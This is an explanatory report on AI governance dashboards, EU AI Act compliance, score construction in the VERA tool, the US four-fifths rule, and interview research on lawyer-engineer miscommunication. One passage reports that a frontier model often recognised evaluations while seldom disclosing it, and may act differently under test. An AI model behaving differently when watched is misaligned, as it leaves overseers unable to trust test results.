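# AI Governance Tools for Lawyers and Compliance Officers: Interface Design, Communication with Engineers, and Effects on Practice

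## Who tests AI systems, who approves them, and what governance tools do

AI governance tools are software that an organisation uses to record, test or report on its AI systems, so that it can oversee them and show that it complies with the law. Some run tests on a model, and others compile answers from the staff who built it into a document. Many include a governance dashboard, a screen that summarises the organisation's AI systems with their test results, risks and compliance status. Engineers supply most of this information, but many of the dashboard's readers are lawyers, compliance officers, privacy officers and risk managers ("legal and compliance staff"), who review AI systems without building them. Their work still depends on technical facts. For example, Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues pointed out in *Stronger Together* (2023) that whether a company breaches privacy law by releasing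 a language model can depend on how likely the model is to have memorised particular documents.

Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the French bank BNP Paribas, describe in *VERA* how those facts used to reach the bank's reviewers. The test programs run from a command line, where the user types instructions as text, so an engineer ran them and brought a summary slide to the review meeting. The reviewers had no way to question the numbers on it. In one review, somebody asked which tests had produced a score of 0.50 for "artificial-intelligence disclosure", that is, whether a model tells people it is an AI. The facts were all in the files, but someone had to search a 209-line log to find the ten responses behind the score.

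The question was reasonable, because a score of 0.50 might mean that the model admitted to being a machine in five conversations out of ten, or that it hedged in all of them. The lawyer might also point out that the legal issue is whether people know they are talking to a machine, and that a plain notice above the chat window could resolve it whatever the model answers. The lawyer could not discuss these points with only a slide to go on.

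Quériaux and colleagues also report a problem with provenance (the record of which test run, model version and data a result came from). Staff wrote the release documents after the tests, so when engineers later repeated or updated a run, the document on file could describe a different evaluation from the latest one. The account covers a single bank, and Quériaux and colleagues had built a product, the VERA dashboard, to fix the problems they list. They blame the way results are passed from the people who run the tests to the people who answer for the system, not the tests themselves.

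### Who decides what

At BNP Paribas, engineers run the tests, while the model owner (the manager who answers for a system in use) and business managers approve the release. Compliance or risk staff supervise the process as the "second line of defence". In this scheme, which is common in banking, the first line is the people who build and run the business and so create its risks. The second line sets rules and challenges the first, and internal auditors, the third line, check afterwards whether the other two did their jobs.

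Each group has a different responsibility. Engineers answer for the test results, and European law will require them or their managers to date and sign the test reports for some systems. The model owner decides whether the system goes live and accepts the remaining risk. Legal counsel decides which laws apply and what role the company has under them, such as "provider" (which develops a system or sells it under its own name) or "deployer" (which uses it). Compliance and risk staff have to judge whether the evidence is good enough to support the approval, often without the power to approve the system themselves. An auditor, perhaps a year later, needs to reconstruct who knew what on the day of the decision.

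Other companies divide the work differently, and the law allows this. *The EU AI Act's Silent Impact on Corporate Roles* (Passador, 2025) argues that the EU AI Act, Europe's main AI law, prescribes what a company must do but not who inside it must do it. The Act in effect treats the company as a single actor, although real firms spread responsibility across specialised jobs. Passador assigns risk management, impact assessments and reports to regulators to compliance officers. In-house counsel handle the allocation of liability and contracts with suppliers, and board secretaries make sure that directors understand the risks. This is a legal scholar's view of who should do what, and in a small firm one lawyer may do all of it.

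However a company divides the work, approval passes between people who cannot easily check one another. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2026), whose team includes a member of the European Commission's AI Office, gives the example of robustness, a system's ability to keep working under errors or attack. An engineer told to assess robustness will pick a benchmark (a fixed set of test items scored by a program) and a numerical threshold. A lawyer reading the same requirement in the Act will think about obligations and the state of the art. Neither can tell whether the benchmark covers the obligation, and the engineer may not know that there is a question.

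### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

The AI Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. The European Commission gives examples of each:

- Unacceptable risk: the Act bans nine practices, among them social scoring and emotion recognition at work.
- High risk: software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan may go on the market only if it meets strict obligations.
- Transparency risk: people must learn that they are dealing with a chatbot, and certain AI-generated content must carry a label.
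- Minimal risk: spam filters and most other systems face no new rules.

Governance tools matter most legally for high-risk systems. The Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator, describes two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. The first covers products, or their safety components, that already need an outside safety check under the EU laws listed in Annex I of the AI Act, such as the rules on medical devices. The second covers systems whose purpose falls within the eight areas of Annex III, which include employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. An Annex III system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but one that profiles people is always high-risk.

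Providers of high-risk systems then have seven main duties:

- Article 9: run a risk management system for as long as the AI system exists, and keep it up to date.
- Article 10: train, validate and test on data that meet quality criteria.
- Article 11: write the technical documentation before the system goes on the market.
- Article 12: make the system log events automatically.
- Article 13: give deployers instructions and enough information to interpret the output.
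- Article 14: design the system so that people can oversee it effectively.
- Article 15: reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that are appropriate to the system's purpose, but it contains no figures, so the provider chooses them. Buscemi and colleagues find no consensus on what threshold for bias, robustness, accuracy or explainability amounts to compliance in a given context, and they expect much of the assessment to rest on expert judgement. A reviewer who sees that a system "passed" therefore needs to know who set the threshold and why they chose that level.

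Most governance tools for the European market would have to help fill in the technical file required by Article 11. *Annex IV*, which the European Commission publishes online, sets the file's minimum contents, including the system's purpose, version, design choices, risk management and plan for monitoring after release. Three requirements matter particularly to people who approve systems. The file must contain test logs and test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". It must give the degree of accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used, so an overall average is not enough. It must also explain why the chosen performance metrics suit the system, which neither an engineer nor a lawyer could easily do alone.

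National authorities also read the file, as do notified bodies, the independent organisations that member states designate to check products. For most Annex III systems, however, Article 43 of the Act lets the provider carry out the assessment itself, so the in-house reviewers are the last people to examine the evidence before the system reaches the market.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Those for Annex III systems were due on 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, did so when it took effect on 27 July 2026. According to its preamble, technical standards, national authorities and assessment procedures were not ready in time. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for those in Annex I products, according to the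 European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, except for a new one on sexual deepfakes that began this month, and its chatbot rule has applied since August 2026. The disputed disclosure score at BNP Paribas therefore concerns a duty that companies already have, while a robustness score mostly concerns one that is still a year or more away.

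### One system's path through the tools

Suppose a bank builds its own system to score loan applicants, a high-risk use under Annex III. The bank first records the system in an inventory, which lists every AI system in the organisation with its owner, purpose, supplier and version. Every later step depends on this inventory, because an unregistered system won't be reviewed. The postponement has also given the date and version fields some legal weight, because they help show whether an older system has changed enough to fall under the Act.

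The product team then fills in a questionnaire that covers whether the system evaluates or profiles individuals and who supplied the training data. Legal counsel uses the answers to settle the risk class, though some software proposes the class itself. A compliance checker is a tool that takes answers or documents about an AI system and reports which legal duties apply, or whether the company meets them. Certain deployers, including lenders, must assess how a high-risk system affects people's fundamental rights, and the amended Act instructs the AI Office to develop a questionnaire template for this, "including through an automated tool". In its assessment, the bank may refer to the data protection assessment it has already made, so its privacy officer doesn't have to repeat the same material.

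Next the engineers run a test suite, a collection of benchmarks and other tests with the program that executes them. It produces model scores, which are numbers computed from the system's behaviour, along with logs and the individual answers. For a loan system, they would want error rates for different groups of applicants as well as overall accuracy. Tests do not cover every requirement. COMPL-AI, an academic and industry project that translates the Act into eighteen technical requirements for language models, has benchmarks for twelve of them. For several of the rest, a tool can only store an attestation, a person's recorded statement that the requirement is met. An attestation may be true, but it relies on that person's word, so a reviewer should be able to see at a glance which entries are attestations.

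A governance tool's dashboard puts inventory, answers and scores on one screen. It may have role-based views, so that lawyers see the items they must judge and security specialists see others. It may also display a compliance score, a number said to show how far the company meets the requirements. Vendors often compute this score from questionnaire answers, so a company can score high even if it has a system that no engineer has tested.

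Before the meeting, the software generates a report, such as a model card (a structured description of a model's purpose, test results and limits) or a draft of the technical file. Counsel and the compliance officer read it and send back questions. The model owner approves the system, refuses it, or approves it on conditions, such as a human check of every rejected application. For a high-risk system, the bank must also issue an EU declaration of conformity, in which it takes responsibility for meeting the Act's requirements, and put a copy in the technical file. If the engineers retrain the model the following month, the scores in that file apply to the old version, and the bank must redo at least the tests and the report.

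### Four outcomes that evidence about these tools can concern

People who say that a governance tool "works" may mean that its users like it, that they read it correctly, that they make better decisions with it, or that the organisation complies better because of it. Researchers can test the first claim with a satisfaction survey and the second with questions that have known answers. To test the third, they would have to watch reviewers decide on systems whose faults the researchers already know. To test the fourth, they would have to examine what the organisation does afterwards to applicants, patients or employees.

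A governance tool that users find useful does not necessarily help them read results correctly or make better decisions. In a small trial of VERA, users rated its usefulness at 4.36 out of 5, yet only three of the ten participants could count from its screens how many benchmarks had run, compared with seven using the raw files. They did better with the dashboard on most other questions, so the high rating was reasonable, but a rating alone could not have identified where the dashboard misled them. Quériaux and colleagues claim that the dashboard affected how participants read the results, but do not claim that it affected deployment decisions. Nearly all the participants were AI researchers.

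Reviewers can read a score correctly and still not make a better decision. They may understand that a score is 0.50 without knowing whether that is acceptable. The benchmark may measure the wrong thing, in which case reading it accurately only makes them more confident in a mistake. Or the launch date may already be fixed, so the review meeting won't affect the decision.

Better review decisions affect only the systems that come up for review. If a sales team buys a CV-sorting service without registering it, even the most careful reviewers will not assess it. When reviewers do refuse a system, people still have to follow that decision after the meeting. An organisation can also produce complete files, signed forms and a green dashboard while treating people exactly as before, which sociologists of law call symbolic compliance. Conversely, a requirement can be useful even if people dislike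 it. A logging requirement that every user hates may still produce the records a regulator uses to prove discrimination.

The fourth outcome cannot yet be observed for the AI Act's high-risk duties, because no company has had to meet Articles 9 to 15. Evidence about whether tools help companies comply has to come from laws that already bind them.

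## How a model score is built and what it can hide

The 0.50 that puzzled reviewers at BNP Paribas came from several calculations. Somebody chose the test questions, the rule for marking an answer, the weight of each benchmark and the threshold for a good score. These choices can change a model's colour on a governance dashboard even when the model stays the same, so a reviewer needs to know roughly how the arithmetic works.

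### From test questions to a requirement score

The bank took its list of requirements from COMPL-AI, a project of ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) set out eighteen requirements, including robustness, privacy and avoiding toxic output. They tested twelve popular models on the twelve measurable requirements, using a suite of public benchmarks. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) counts about 27 benchmarks in the suite and notes that none of the models fully complied. Guldimann and colleagues fault the benchmarks as well as the models. They add that developers might show better compliance by giving regulators information they now keep private, so a low score can partly reflect how little outsiders can test.

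VERA, the bank's dashboard, keeps COMPL-AI's requirements. From the description by Quériaux and colleagues, its calculation has five steps:

1. The program sends the model a test item, such as a request for help with a crime, and marks the response.
2. It combines the marks into a benchmark result. In the published runs it used up to 150 items per benchmark and reduced each public benchmark to a pass or a fail.
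3. It averages the benchmark results into a score between 0 and 1 for each requirement, using weights stored in a separate file.
4. It averages four of the requirement scores, again with weights, into an overall score out of 100 called the Trust Factor.
5. It assigns a band: red below 40, orange between 40 and 70, green above 70.

Each step in building the score removes detail. One model in the published runs had a capability score of 0.800, which means that it passed four of five benchmarks, not that 80% of its answers were right. If the pass mark were 60%, a model with 61% correct answers and a model with 95% would get the same result. Quériaux and colleagues therefore warn against comparing these scores with the accuracy figures in a developer's model card.

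The names of the requirements can also mislead. VERA's "toxicity" score draws on RealToxicityPrompts, which tests whether a model completes sentences abusively, and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether it repeats popular falsehoods. A lawyer worried about insults to customers would probably want only the RealToxicityPrompts results. The "privacy" score comes from a scan of 230 synthetic banking documents in which the team had planted identifiers and contact details. The model isn't prompted during the scan, so the score can't show whether it would reveal a customer's data.

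### What reviewers see in VERA

VERA runs in a browser on the bank's own infrastructure because the bank doesn't let prompts and answers pass through an outside company. The summary page has a gauge for the Trust Factor, a coverage figure (the share of requirements with a result) and a table that lists failed requirements first and healthy ones last. Clicking on a requirement shows its benchmarks, their values and a single answer from the model. With this view, someone would not have had to search the 209-line log, although one answer out of ten might not have been enough to explain the 0.50.

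Quériaux and colleagues built three role-based views, one each for responsible-AI staff, security specialists and data scientists. They say legal reviewers also need their own view, but none of the three is specifically for that group.

To keep the documents consistent with the tests, every run generates its own model card, a datasheet describing the data, and an export that names the run. The record also includes the code version and a content digest, a short string that is computed from the files and changes if anyone edits them. An auditor can then confirm which run a figure came from. The bank must still check that the model in use is the one it tested.

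Six of the requirements have no benchmark, and VERA handles them separately. Named reviewers judge explainability and corrigibility (whether people can correct a system or switch it off) against a written rubric. Staff cover three more with forms attached to the run. The screen marks these five human judgements as attestations. For the sixth, environmental impact, VERA measures the electricity used by the test itself (0.0169 kilowatt-hours in one run), but not the far larger amount used in training.

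### The Trust Factor, worked through

Quériaux and colleagues ran VERA on four small open-weight models, which anyone can download, released in 2023 or 2024. None of the runs were used to decide whether to release a model, and the team had enough computing power to test only five of the twelve measurable requirements. Four of these make up the Trust Factor. The fifth, capability, is excluded because a more capable model is not necessarily safer. For every score, higher is better.

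| | Weight | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber resilience | 0.35 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.500 |
| Toxicity | 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.750 | 0.596 |
| Privacy | 0.20 | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.728 |
| Robustness | 0.20 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Trust Factor | | 66.4 | 58.9 | 66.4 | 67.0 |
| Band | | orange | orange | orange | orange |

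For Llama 3.1 8B the calculation is:

0.35 × 0.375 + 0.25 × 0.750 + 0.20 × 0.728 + 0.20 × 1.000 = 0.664

VERA multiplies this by 100 and shows 66.4, in orange. More than half of the total has nothing to do with Llama. Privacy contributes 14.6 points and robustness 20, the same for all four models. The privacy score can't vary because the scan reads the same documents each time. The robustness score is constant because the proper test didn't run. That test needs the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word, which the bank's model-serving software does not expose. VERA ran a simpler check instead, and every model got full marks.

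In an internal review at the bank, someone had already mistaken the result of a substitute check for a real measurement because the interface displayed the two in the same way. VERA now flags such a result as "fallback" when the test runs, and the flag also appears in the requirements table and the exported documents. The table also lists degraded results above healthy ones. But the gauge doesn't show the flag, even though the substitute check accounts for a fifth of the weight in its score. If VERA treated robustness as missing and spread its weight over the other three requirements, Llama's Trust Factor would fall from 66.4 to 58.0.

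The weights matter just as much. Suppose a bank wants the model only for internal work on client files. It might care less about attacks and insults from outside, and set the weights at 0.20 for cyber resilience, 0.20 for toxicity, 0.30 for privacy and 0.30 for robustness. Llama's total then becomes 74.3, which is green, even though its answers are the same and the extra weight has gone to the two scores that don't depend on the model. Llama and Gemma also now rank above Mistral, which scores 73.8.

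A missing test can affect the score more than a change of weights. VERA calculates the Trust Factor from whichever of the four requirements a run covers, and rescales their weights to add up to one. If the cyber resilience test, where Llama did worst, had crashed, the model would have scored 82.0 on the remaining three and gone from orange to green. The reviewer could have noticed the missing test only from the coverage figure and the table.

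Even with all four results in place, strong scores can make up for weak ones. Llama and Gemma each score 0.375 for cyber resilience and Qwen scores 0.250, all below the 0.40 threshold and therefore in VERA's red band. Quériaux and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer who looked only at the gauge would not see that cyber resilience was holding the models back. They also admit that the bands differ only by colour, which is a problem for colour-blind readers.

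### Selection rates and confidence intervals

American employment lawyers have worked with a much simpler score for decades. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) include a "four-fifths rule" for tests and other methods of choosing staff. The employer calculates the percentage of applicants it selects from each race, sex or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest one. Federal agencies generally treat a result below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for that group. *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979), by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and four other agencies, gives the example of an employer that hires 60% of white applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The ratios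 are 0.80 for Hispanic applicants and 0.75 for American Indian applicants, so only the latter falls below the threshold.

Suppose an employer's screening software selects 6 of 20 women and 8 of 20 men, which are rates of 30% and 40% and a ratio of 0.75. At a much larger company, the software selects 3,000 of 10,000 women and 4,000 of 10,000 men, which also gives 0.75. A dashboard that displayed only the ratio would flag both companies identically. But if the first employer had selected one more woman, its ratio would have been 0.875 and the flag would have disappeared, whereas the second would have had to select 200 more women to reach 0.80.

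Chance could easily explain the first result. If the employer had drawn 14 of the 40 names at random, then about 74% of the time one sex would have outnumbered the other by at least two, as the men did here.

A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. The method used to build a 95% interval would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated samples. The true value here is the ratio the software would produce over a very long run of similar applicants. With a standard approximation for ratios, the small employer's interval runs from 0.32 to 1.77, so its data are compatible with software that strongly favours men and with software that favours women. The large employer's interval runs from 0.72 to 0.78, entirely below four-fifths. The large employer can be fairly sure that the gap is not due to chance, but it still has to find the cause. The software might penalise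 career breaks, or the men who applied might have had more of the experience the job needs.

Under the guidelines, a ratio below 0.80 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. The agencies may then look at results over a longer period or from similar use elsewhere. A ratio above 0.80 can still count if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. A governance tool that reduces the 0.80 threshold to a red or green light leaves out these qualifications.

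The same reasoning applies to tests of a model. If the disclosure score of 0.50 meant that the model admitted to being an AI in five conversations out of ten, the 95% interval for its true rate would run from about 0.24 to 0.76, or from VERA's red band to its green one. VERA estimates its intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly redrawing results at random from those it already has and recording how far the score moves. It gives Llama's cyber resilience score an interval of 0.355 to 0.395. Nearly all the other intervals in the published runs have zero width, probably because redrawing the answers didn't turn any benchmark's pass into a fail. A lawyer could mistake a zero-width interval for certainty, when it may only reflect how coarse the score is. Intervals of this kind also don't account for a badly chosen benchmark or a substitute check.

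### The four-fifths rule in 2026

The rule's legal standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the guidelines are unlawful. Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. The opinion's main argument is that employers who face liability for unequal results alone will start making decisions by race to avoid it. By this reasoning, a disparity should lead to liability only where it reflects a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court read the law more broadly in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), holding that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motive.

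After the opinion, OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed the guidelines from its hiring regulations. The EEOC is also moving to rescind its copy. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The EEOC does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December. According to the EEOC's summary, the change would not affect how other agencies interpret the guidelines. The Labor Department's copy was still in the federal code in mid-June.

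Employers can still face claims over unequal results, because Congress wrote this form of liability into Title VII in 1991 and the guidelines only interpret it. *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (Daily Report, 2026) makes this point to employers, and experts consulted for *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* (Maurer, 2026) advise them not to abandon adverse-impact analysis. Even the Office of Legal Counsel accepts that statistics may help prove intentional discrimination. A company therefore still has reason to calculate the ratio, but a label such as "fails the four-fifths rule" needs a note on which agency's rule it means and whether that agency still applies it.

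### Why a score is not a legal conclusion

The legal meaning of a selection-rate ratio can change even when the ratio doesn't. At the start of 2026, every federal enforcement agency treated a ratio of 0.75 as evidence of adverse impact. By the summer, the Justice Department had rejected the framework they had relied on. The agencies had already written in 1979 that the four-fifths rule was "not intended as a legal definition", and an employer with a low ratio could defend itself by showing that its selection method was valid for the job.

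VERA's thresholds have even less legal authority, since no regulator set them. Quériaux and colleagues describe 0.40 and 0.70 as policy choices and call the scores technical proxies for the requirements. In the first version of VERA, the weights were part of the program, so each dispute over a weight required a code change and a new release. The team moved the weights into files that staff can edit and compare. VERA also records them with each run, so an auditor could notice if somebody had changed them the week before a launch.

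COMPL-AI has no official status either. The EU did not fund it, it is not one of the harmonised standards that support the AI Act, and its developers state that it is not official auditing software. The finding in a summary of the project that no model was "fully compliant" refers to the project's own requirements. The Act's high-risk duties apply to a system with a particular purpose, such as one a bank uses to decide who gets a loan. A benchmark run on Llama alone leaves out the bank's instructions to the model, its filters and the employees who check the output.

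Some duties also have no agreed measure. Explainability and corrigibility have no accepted technical definition, so engineers have nothing definite to test. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* lists no technical measure under human agency, although Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight. The Trust Factor covers four of eighteen requirements, and a lawyer cannot use it to judge whether a loan officer could realistically overrule the system.

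Finally, a model may behave differently in use than it does in a test. One reason is that customers don't write like benchmark authors. A more recent one is that models can often detect that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the US think tank IAPS, cites a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. The model disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so reviewers reading its answers would rarely see any sign of it.

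A model that detects signs of a test will not necessarily change its behaviour, and the small models that VERA ran may be much less able to detect them. The risk also depends on the requirement, because a model is unlikely to underperform on exam questions but might respond more cautiously to harmful requests during a test. A good score for toxicity or cyber resilience is therefore weaker evidence about a frontier model than the same score would have been a few years ago, so reviewers have more need for records from actual use.

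### Whether to show a single number

A dashboard could show only the separate results, but an overall score helps reviewers triage, or decide what to look at first. A compliance officer with two hundred systems can't open every requirement of each one, and Quériaux and colleagues note that time limits how much of an evaluation a reviewer can inspect before a release meeting. The EEOC gave a similar reason for the four-fifths rule in 1979, calling it a practical way to keep the agencies' attention on serious discrepancies. In VERA's small user study, participants gained most on a question about results that the dashboard had already sorted into bands.

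A single number also makes it easier to compare models, at least those given the same tests. Without one, reviewers would still have to weigh privacy against toxicity, but each would do it without showing how, and perhaps differently from one week to the next. A formula makes the weights visible, so the lawyer can see that privacy counts for 0.20 and argue that it should count for more.

The argument against a single number is that people will use it for more than triage. A manager who chose a customer chatbot by Trust Factor would pick Mistral, which has the highest total of the four models but scored worst on toxicity, the most relevant test. Mistral's lead is also too small to mean much, because the tests aren't precise enough to justify a decimal place. It is 0.6 points ahead of Llama, but the interval for Llama's cyber resilience score alone could put Llama's total anywhere between 65.7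 and 67.1.

Quériaux and colleagues call the Trust Factor "a navigational summary rather than a verdict", but they display it on a gauge with the same colour bands they use for verdicts. A manager who sees green will probably take it as permission. A plain number, next to the coverage figure and the lowest requirement score, would work just as well for sorting the queue and wouldn't suggest approval.

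The gauge could instead take the colour of the worst-scoring requirement. Llama, Qwen and Gemma would then be red and Mistral orange, and no change of weights could turn them green. This rule would suit a requirement that the bank treats as essential. But if the bank applied it to all twelve measurable requirements, almost every system might be red, and the gauge would no longer help anyone decide where to start.

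## Interviews: why engineers and legal staff misunderstand each other

Redesigning a gauge helps only if the screen causes the misunderstanding. Researchers have looked for other causes by interviewing the people who write requirements, build software and review it. The most direct evidence about lawyers and engineers comes from privacy law, because European companies have had to follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) since 2018. Interviewers who study AI teams have mostly talked to data scientists, designers and product managers.

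### How a privacy requirement gets lost

Horstmann, Domiks and colleagues (2024), in *Those things are written by lawyers, and programmers are reading that*, interviewed ten software developers, ten privacy experts and ten team coordinators from 16 countries. They recruited participants on the freelancing site Upwork and spoke to each for about an hour. They added the coordinators, such as product owners and project managers, after the first ten interviews because participants kept describing them as the people who carried messages between developers and privacy experts.

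The team used grounded theory, which builds an explanation from interviews instead of testing one chosen beforehand. They concluded that privacy experts and developers know too little about each other's work, and that the way companies pass requirements between the two groups doesn't make up for this lack of knowledge.

Problems can start before anyone writes a requirement. The experts need to know what data the product collects and where it stores them, but five of the ten said they didn't always get this information. The experts then write requirements from the law, often without understanding how developers work, and a coordinator usually forwards them. Of the 20 experts and developers, 19 said they often had no direct contact with the other group.

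Developers have to work out what to build. Horstmann and colleagues showed participants sample requirements, including one for "access control" on a database. Seven developers and six coordinators said they would need a clearer definition. One coordinator wanted to know which users would get access, what type, and whether it covered the whole table or only parts of it. Limits on how long the company may keep data can also be complicated. Another coordinator pointed out that a deleted form still exists in the backup and returns when somebody restores it.

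Developers therefore asked for concrete steps, but the privacy experts often lacked the technical knowledge to provide them. For example, a lawyer who has never thought about backups won't write an instruction that covers them.

The same lack of knowledge affects the last step, checking the work. Eight experts relied on colleagues to tell them whether the software met the requirements, and five said they didn't have the skills to check it themselves. Five also said their companies had no process for checking. "It's normally just sent out and then that's it," one of them said. The company ends up with an attestation that the software meets the requirements, even if a dashboard later displays it beside test results.

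Horstmann and colleagues found three patterns of communication. In the most common one, the expert sends the requirements and the developers resolve any questions themselves, often because the company hired an outside consultant only to write the requirements document. In the other two, the expert and the developers either exchange comments in the document or meet to talk. A governance tool with a comment field would support written exchanges, but it wouldn't help developers reach a consultant whose contract had ended.

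The two sides also understood "privacy" differently. When asked about data privacy, eight of the ten coordinators discussed encryption and authentication, which are security measures. Encryption keeps intruders out, but the company can still use its customers' data for a purpose they never agreed to. A coordinator who reports that the data are encrypted may sincerely believe this answers the lawyer's question.

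Six experts also said that developers saw them as a disruption, or "the blocker", as one put it. The developers' most common complaint, made by six of them, was that their employers didn't treat privacy as a priority. One developer had never seen anyone do a proper formal assessment of finished software against its privacy requirements, even in larger organisations.

The sample probably exaggerates some problems and understates others. Freelance and part-time developers mentioned missing context more often than full-time employees did, and a study that recruits on Upwork will include many of them. Of the 31 developers invited, 15 declined, compared with 2 of the 12 privacy experts, so the developers who took part may care more about privacy than most.

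*Visualizing Privacy-Relevant Data Flows in Android Applications* (Khedkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) reports similar complaints from the legal side, based on interviews with 16 legal experts and data protection officers, the people who monitor an organisation's compliance with the GDPR. One officer said that developers and lawyers should assess the risks to personal data together before any processing starts, but that they don't communicate and live "in two completely different worlds". Another had never seen a tool that scanned code for general privacy problems rather than security problems. A third remembered early prototypes from around 2020 that never went into production.

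Khedkar and colleagues take these answers as evidence of a widespread lack of tools. However, they were introducing their own tool, and they include only a handful of quotations from the interviews, without explaining how they chose the participants or what they asked. The remark about two worlds also describes people who never meet, and someone would still have to arrange a meeting even if software gave them something to discuss.

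### What "accuracy" and "explanation" mean to each side

Some misunderstandings are about words. The ICO, the British data protection regulator, warns in *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* that "accuracy" has different meanings in data protection and in AI. In data protection law, it means that the personal data an organisation holds are correct and, where necessary, up to date. In AI, it means how often a system gives the right answer. A bank could hold correct records of an applicant's income and debts and still use a model that is often wrong about who will repay. If the privacy officer reads "accuracy: 94%" as a statement about the bank's records, a longer label on the dashboard would correct the mistake.

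"Explanation" is a harder term. For *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 14 experts in AI regulation and design, recruited from European universities and public institutions. The experts sorted 40 cards that named ways to explain or challenge a decision, and discussed an algorithm that the French family benefits agency used to flag possible fraud.

Schmude and colleagues draw on the interviews to distinguish descriptive explanations of how a system works from normative explanations of why its decisions and its use are justified. If the system flagged a parent, a descriptive explanation might list the facts that raised the risk score. A normative explanation would have to give the agency's reasons for investigating people based on such facts. One participant objected that a description of the system doesn't show that the decision is "correct, accurate,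 and legit".

Engineers can describe how a system reached a result, for example by ranking the inputs by their influence. They can't justify the result by running another test, because the justification depends on a policy that somebody else chose. A lawyer who asks for "the explanation" and receives a chart of influential inputs may have wanted the justification, the description or both.

In a February 2025 ruling on an automated credit assessment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person assessed can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to what AI researchers call a counterfactual explanation.

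An engineer could therefore supply complete technical documentation and still not meet the duty. A lawyer working alone could write a clear and sensible account of how the bank judges applicants that doesn't match what the model does. To explain a refused loan properly, the engineer and lawyer would have to write the text together and test the counterfactual on the real model. A dashboard could include a field for their explanation, but someone else would need to fill in a separate field for the justification, probably the manager who decided to use the system.

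### What each side accepts as proof

People who agree on a word's meaning may still disagree about what would settle the question. For *How AI Developers Overcome Communication Challenges in a Multidisciplinary Team*, Piorkowski, Park and colleagues (2021) interviewed three data scientists and a strategy consultant at IBM in ten sessions. The four built AI systems for other teams in the company. In six sessions, participants went through slides and documents they had used to explain their work.

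The consultant spent two to three days on three slides about precision and recall. Precision is the share of the system's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of relevant cases that it flags. The client team came to understand both terms but still couldn't relate them to their business. They were also used to software with fixed rules, and would point to one fact in a record and insist that it should always produce a match, but the data scientists' model combined many facts and was sometimes wrong.

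No lawyers took part, and the clients' views come second-hand from the IBM team. But a compliance officer might easily bring the same expectation to a review, because a legal duty usually sounds like something a company either meets or doesn't. One of Horstmann's coordinators was stuck on this problem after customers asked to download their invoices, which contained data about the company's employees. The team was still discussing the project with the privacy officer because it couldn't be completely certain that the data would always be secure.

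People who build AI products also disagree among themselves about evidence. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies, none of them lawyers or compliance staff. Participants reported that technical staff judged fairness mainly by a model's output, while designers and product managers thought about the harm that users would notice. One product manager turned ordinary team meetings into joint evaluations, in which everyone discussed what false positives and false negatives would mean for each use of the product.

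Numbers were the easiest way to persuade the technical staff. The same product manager began scoring models from 1 to 10 and gave low scores to those without a fairness analysis. "Engineers, they just don't like low scores," the manager explained. Another used a fairness toolkit for the same purpose but admitted that its numbers lost much of the nuance. A score introduced to get engineers' attention could later appear on a dashboard, where a lawyer would probably take it for a measure of the model's fairness.

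Legal reviewers seem to rely on a different kind of proof. The privacy experts who couldn't read code asked the responsible colleague whether the work was done. The colleague's answer may be weak evidence about the software, but it establishes who is accountable if the answer is false. Annex IV requires signed test reports, which combine both kinds of proof.

### Who joins late, and who can insist

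The later reviewers join a project, the more work it takes to address their objections. Nine of Horstmann's ten privacy experts said they usually took part from the beginning, but five had also joined projects only when asked, and four had joined when the product was already in use. Three developers said privacy work normally started in the testing phase. By then the team may have to rebuild parts of the system to collect less data, a change that would have taken little work at the design stage.

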